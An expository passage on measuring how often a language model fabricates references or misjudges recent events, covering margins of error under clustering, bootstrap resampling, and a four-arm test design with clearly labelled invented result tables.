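Suppose a model gives 100 answers with ten references each and fabricates 20% of the references. If the references were independent, the margin of error would be 2.5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between references in the same answer, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the margin grows to 4.8 points. The 1,000 references provide only as much information as 270 independent ones. If every list were either entirely real or entirely fabricated, the correlation would be 1, and the 1,000 references would provide only as much information as 100 independent ones.

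Asking for longer lists therefore does little to narrow the margin. Going from ten to 20 references in each of the 100 answers reduces it only from 4.8 to 4.5 points, assuming the same correlation. Collecting 200 answers with ten references each reduces it to 3.4.

In practice, lists vary in length and nobody knows ρ in advance, so the tester can use a method called the bootstrap instead. From a test with 100 topics, a program draws 100 topics at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the references for each topic it draws. It then recalculates the fabrication rate and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates gives the margin. The program must draw whole topics because drawing individual references would treat them as independent again.

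A model may still fabricate sometimes even if a test finds no fabrications. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in 100 independent answers is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a true rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. For *n* independent answers, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

Clustering weakens this result too. If a tester finds no fabrications among 100 references from ten answers, and the correlation is again 0.3, the references provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. The true rate could then be as high as about 11%. The tester would have to take the correlation from another test, because it can't be estimated from a sample with no fabrications.

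Comparing two settings on the same questions can reduce the uncertainty. A topic that is hard without search is often hard with search as well, and the comparison removes this shared variation. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates and *r* is the correlation between them across topics, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂).

For example, if the two standard errors are 1.6 and 0.7 points, the margin of error for the difference is 3.4 points with no correlation and 2.7 points with a correlation of 0.5.

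### A complete test

The following design tests one model on references and recent events, each with search off and on, which makes four arms. The tester uses an API for all four because consumer apps don't always let users turn search off. The tester can then run a smaller sample in the consumer app to see whether the same questions cause errors there.

To test references, the tester chooses 100 well-known and 100 obscure topics from several fields. The prompt asks for up to ten scholarly works on a topic, with full citation details and one sentence on what each work found. It also tells the model to list fewer works, or none, if it isn't sure they exist. The sentence on findings lets the tester check whether each work says what the model claims, as well as whether it exists.

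To test current events, the tester writes 250 questions about true events and 250 about equally surprising false ones. Each question asks neutrally whether the event happened and allows the model to answer that it doesn't know. At least two people confirm the true events from independent reports and check that the false events neither happened nor appear in any report.

All the events should date from several months after the model's training cutoff. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, so a test of that model might start with events from October. With search off, the model can't know about these events, so the best answer is that it can't tell, and correct verdicts are mostly lucky guesses.

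The numbers of topics and events follow from the margins of error. With 100 topics of each kind, the margin for either kind is 4.8 points under the assumptions above. For independent yes-or-no results, the required sample is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin².

At an error rate of 20%, a margin of five points requires 246 events, which is why the design has 250 of each kind.

The tester asks every question with both search settings on each of three days, in random order and in a new conversation each time. This produces 1,200 answers about references and 3,000 about events. The extra runs show how much the answers vary, but they barely reduce the margin. If references to the same topic on different days are as alike as those in a single answer, the margin for all 200 topics falls from 3.4 points with one run to 3.2 with three.

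A verifier looks up every reference, and a judge model compares each real work with the sentence about its findings. People check 200 accepted and 200 rejected references from each of the two reference arms so the tester can correct the rates for the verifier's errors. If all 200 accepted references in an arm are real, up to about 1.5% of the other accepted references could still be fabricated.

The checking would probably cost more than running the model. At TecAdmin's prices for Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), the whole test would cost about $840 plus search fees, assuming 3,000 output tokens for every answer and 20,000 input tokens for every answer with search. At five minutes per reference, the 800 checks by hand would take about 67 hours, not counting the time to check the judge model and confirm the events.

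The results for references could look like this. **All figures in this table are invented.**

| References (invented results) | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 600 | 600 |
| Answers for which the model searched | 0 | 552 |
| Answers with no references | 90 | 12 |
| References given | 4,080 | 5,292 |
| Fabricated | 20% (± 3.2) | 3% (± 1.4) |
| Corrupted | 18% | 6% |
| Correct details, but doesn't support the sentence | 9% | 11% |
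| Sound | 53% | 80% |
| Answers with at least one fabrication | 48% | 13% |
| Sound references per answer | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The last row is included so that a model isn't rewarded simply for giving few references. A model that listed one famous paper per topic might never fabricate, but it would supply at most one sound reference per answer. A single "error rate" would also be misleading, because in this example search sharply reduces fabrication while the share of references that don't support the sentence citing them rises slightly.

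The results for events need separate columns for true and false ones. **All figures in this table are also invented.**

| Events (invented results) | True, search off | True, search on | False, search off | False, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model says it happened | 8% | 88% | 6% | 9% |
| Model says it didn't happen | 22% | 4% | 34% | 83% |
| Model says it can't tell | 70% | 8% | 60% | 8% |

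Each column covers 250 events, so the margins of error are at most about six percentage points. With search off, the 22% of answers that deny a true event matter most, because the model had no basis for denying any event. For the same reason, it deserves little credit for correctly rejecting 34% of the false events.

With search on, the log can show whether the model searched before each of the remaining denials. Suppose the model searched for 690 of the 750 answers about true events, and 21 of the 30 denials were among the other 60. The denial rate would then be 35% without a search and 1.3% with one. The developer would first try to make the model search more often, although those 60 questions may have differed from the rest in other ways that made denials more likely. To test this, the tester could ask the same 60 questions again with an explicit instruction to search.
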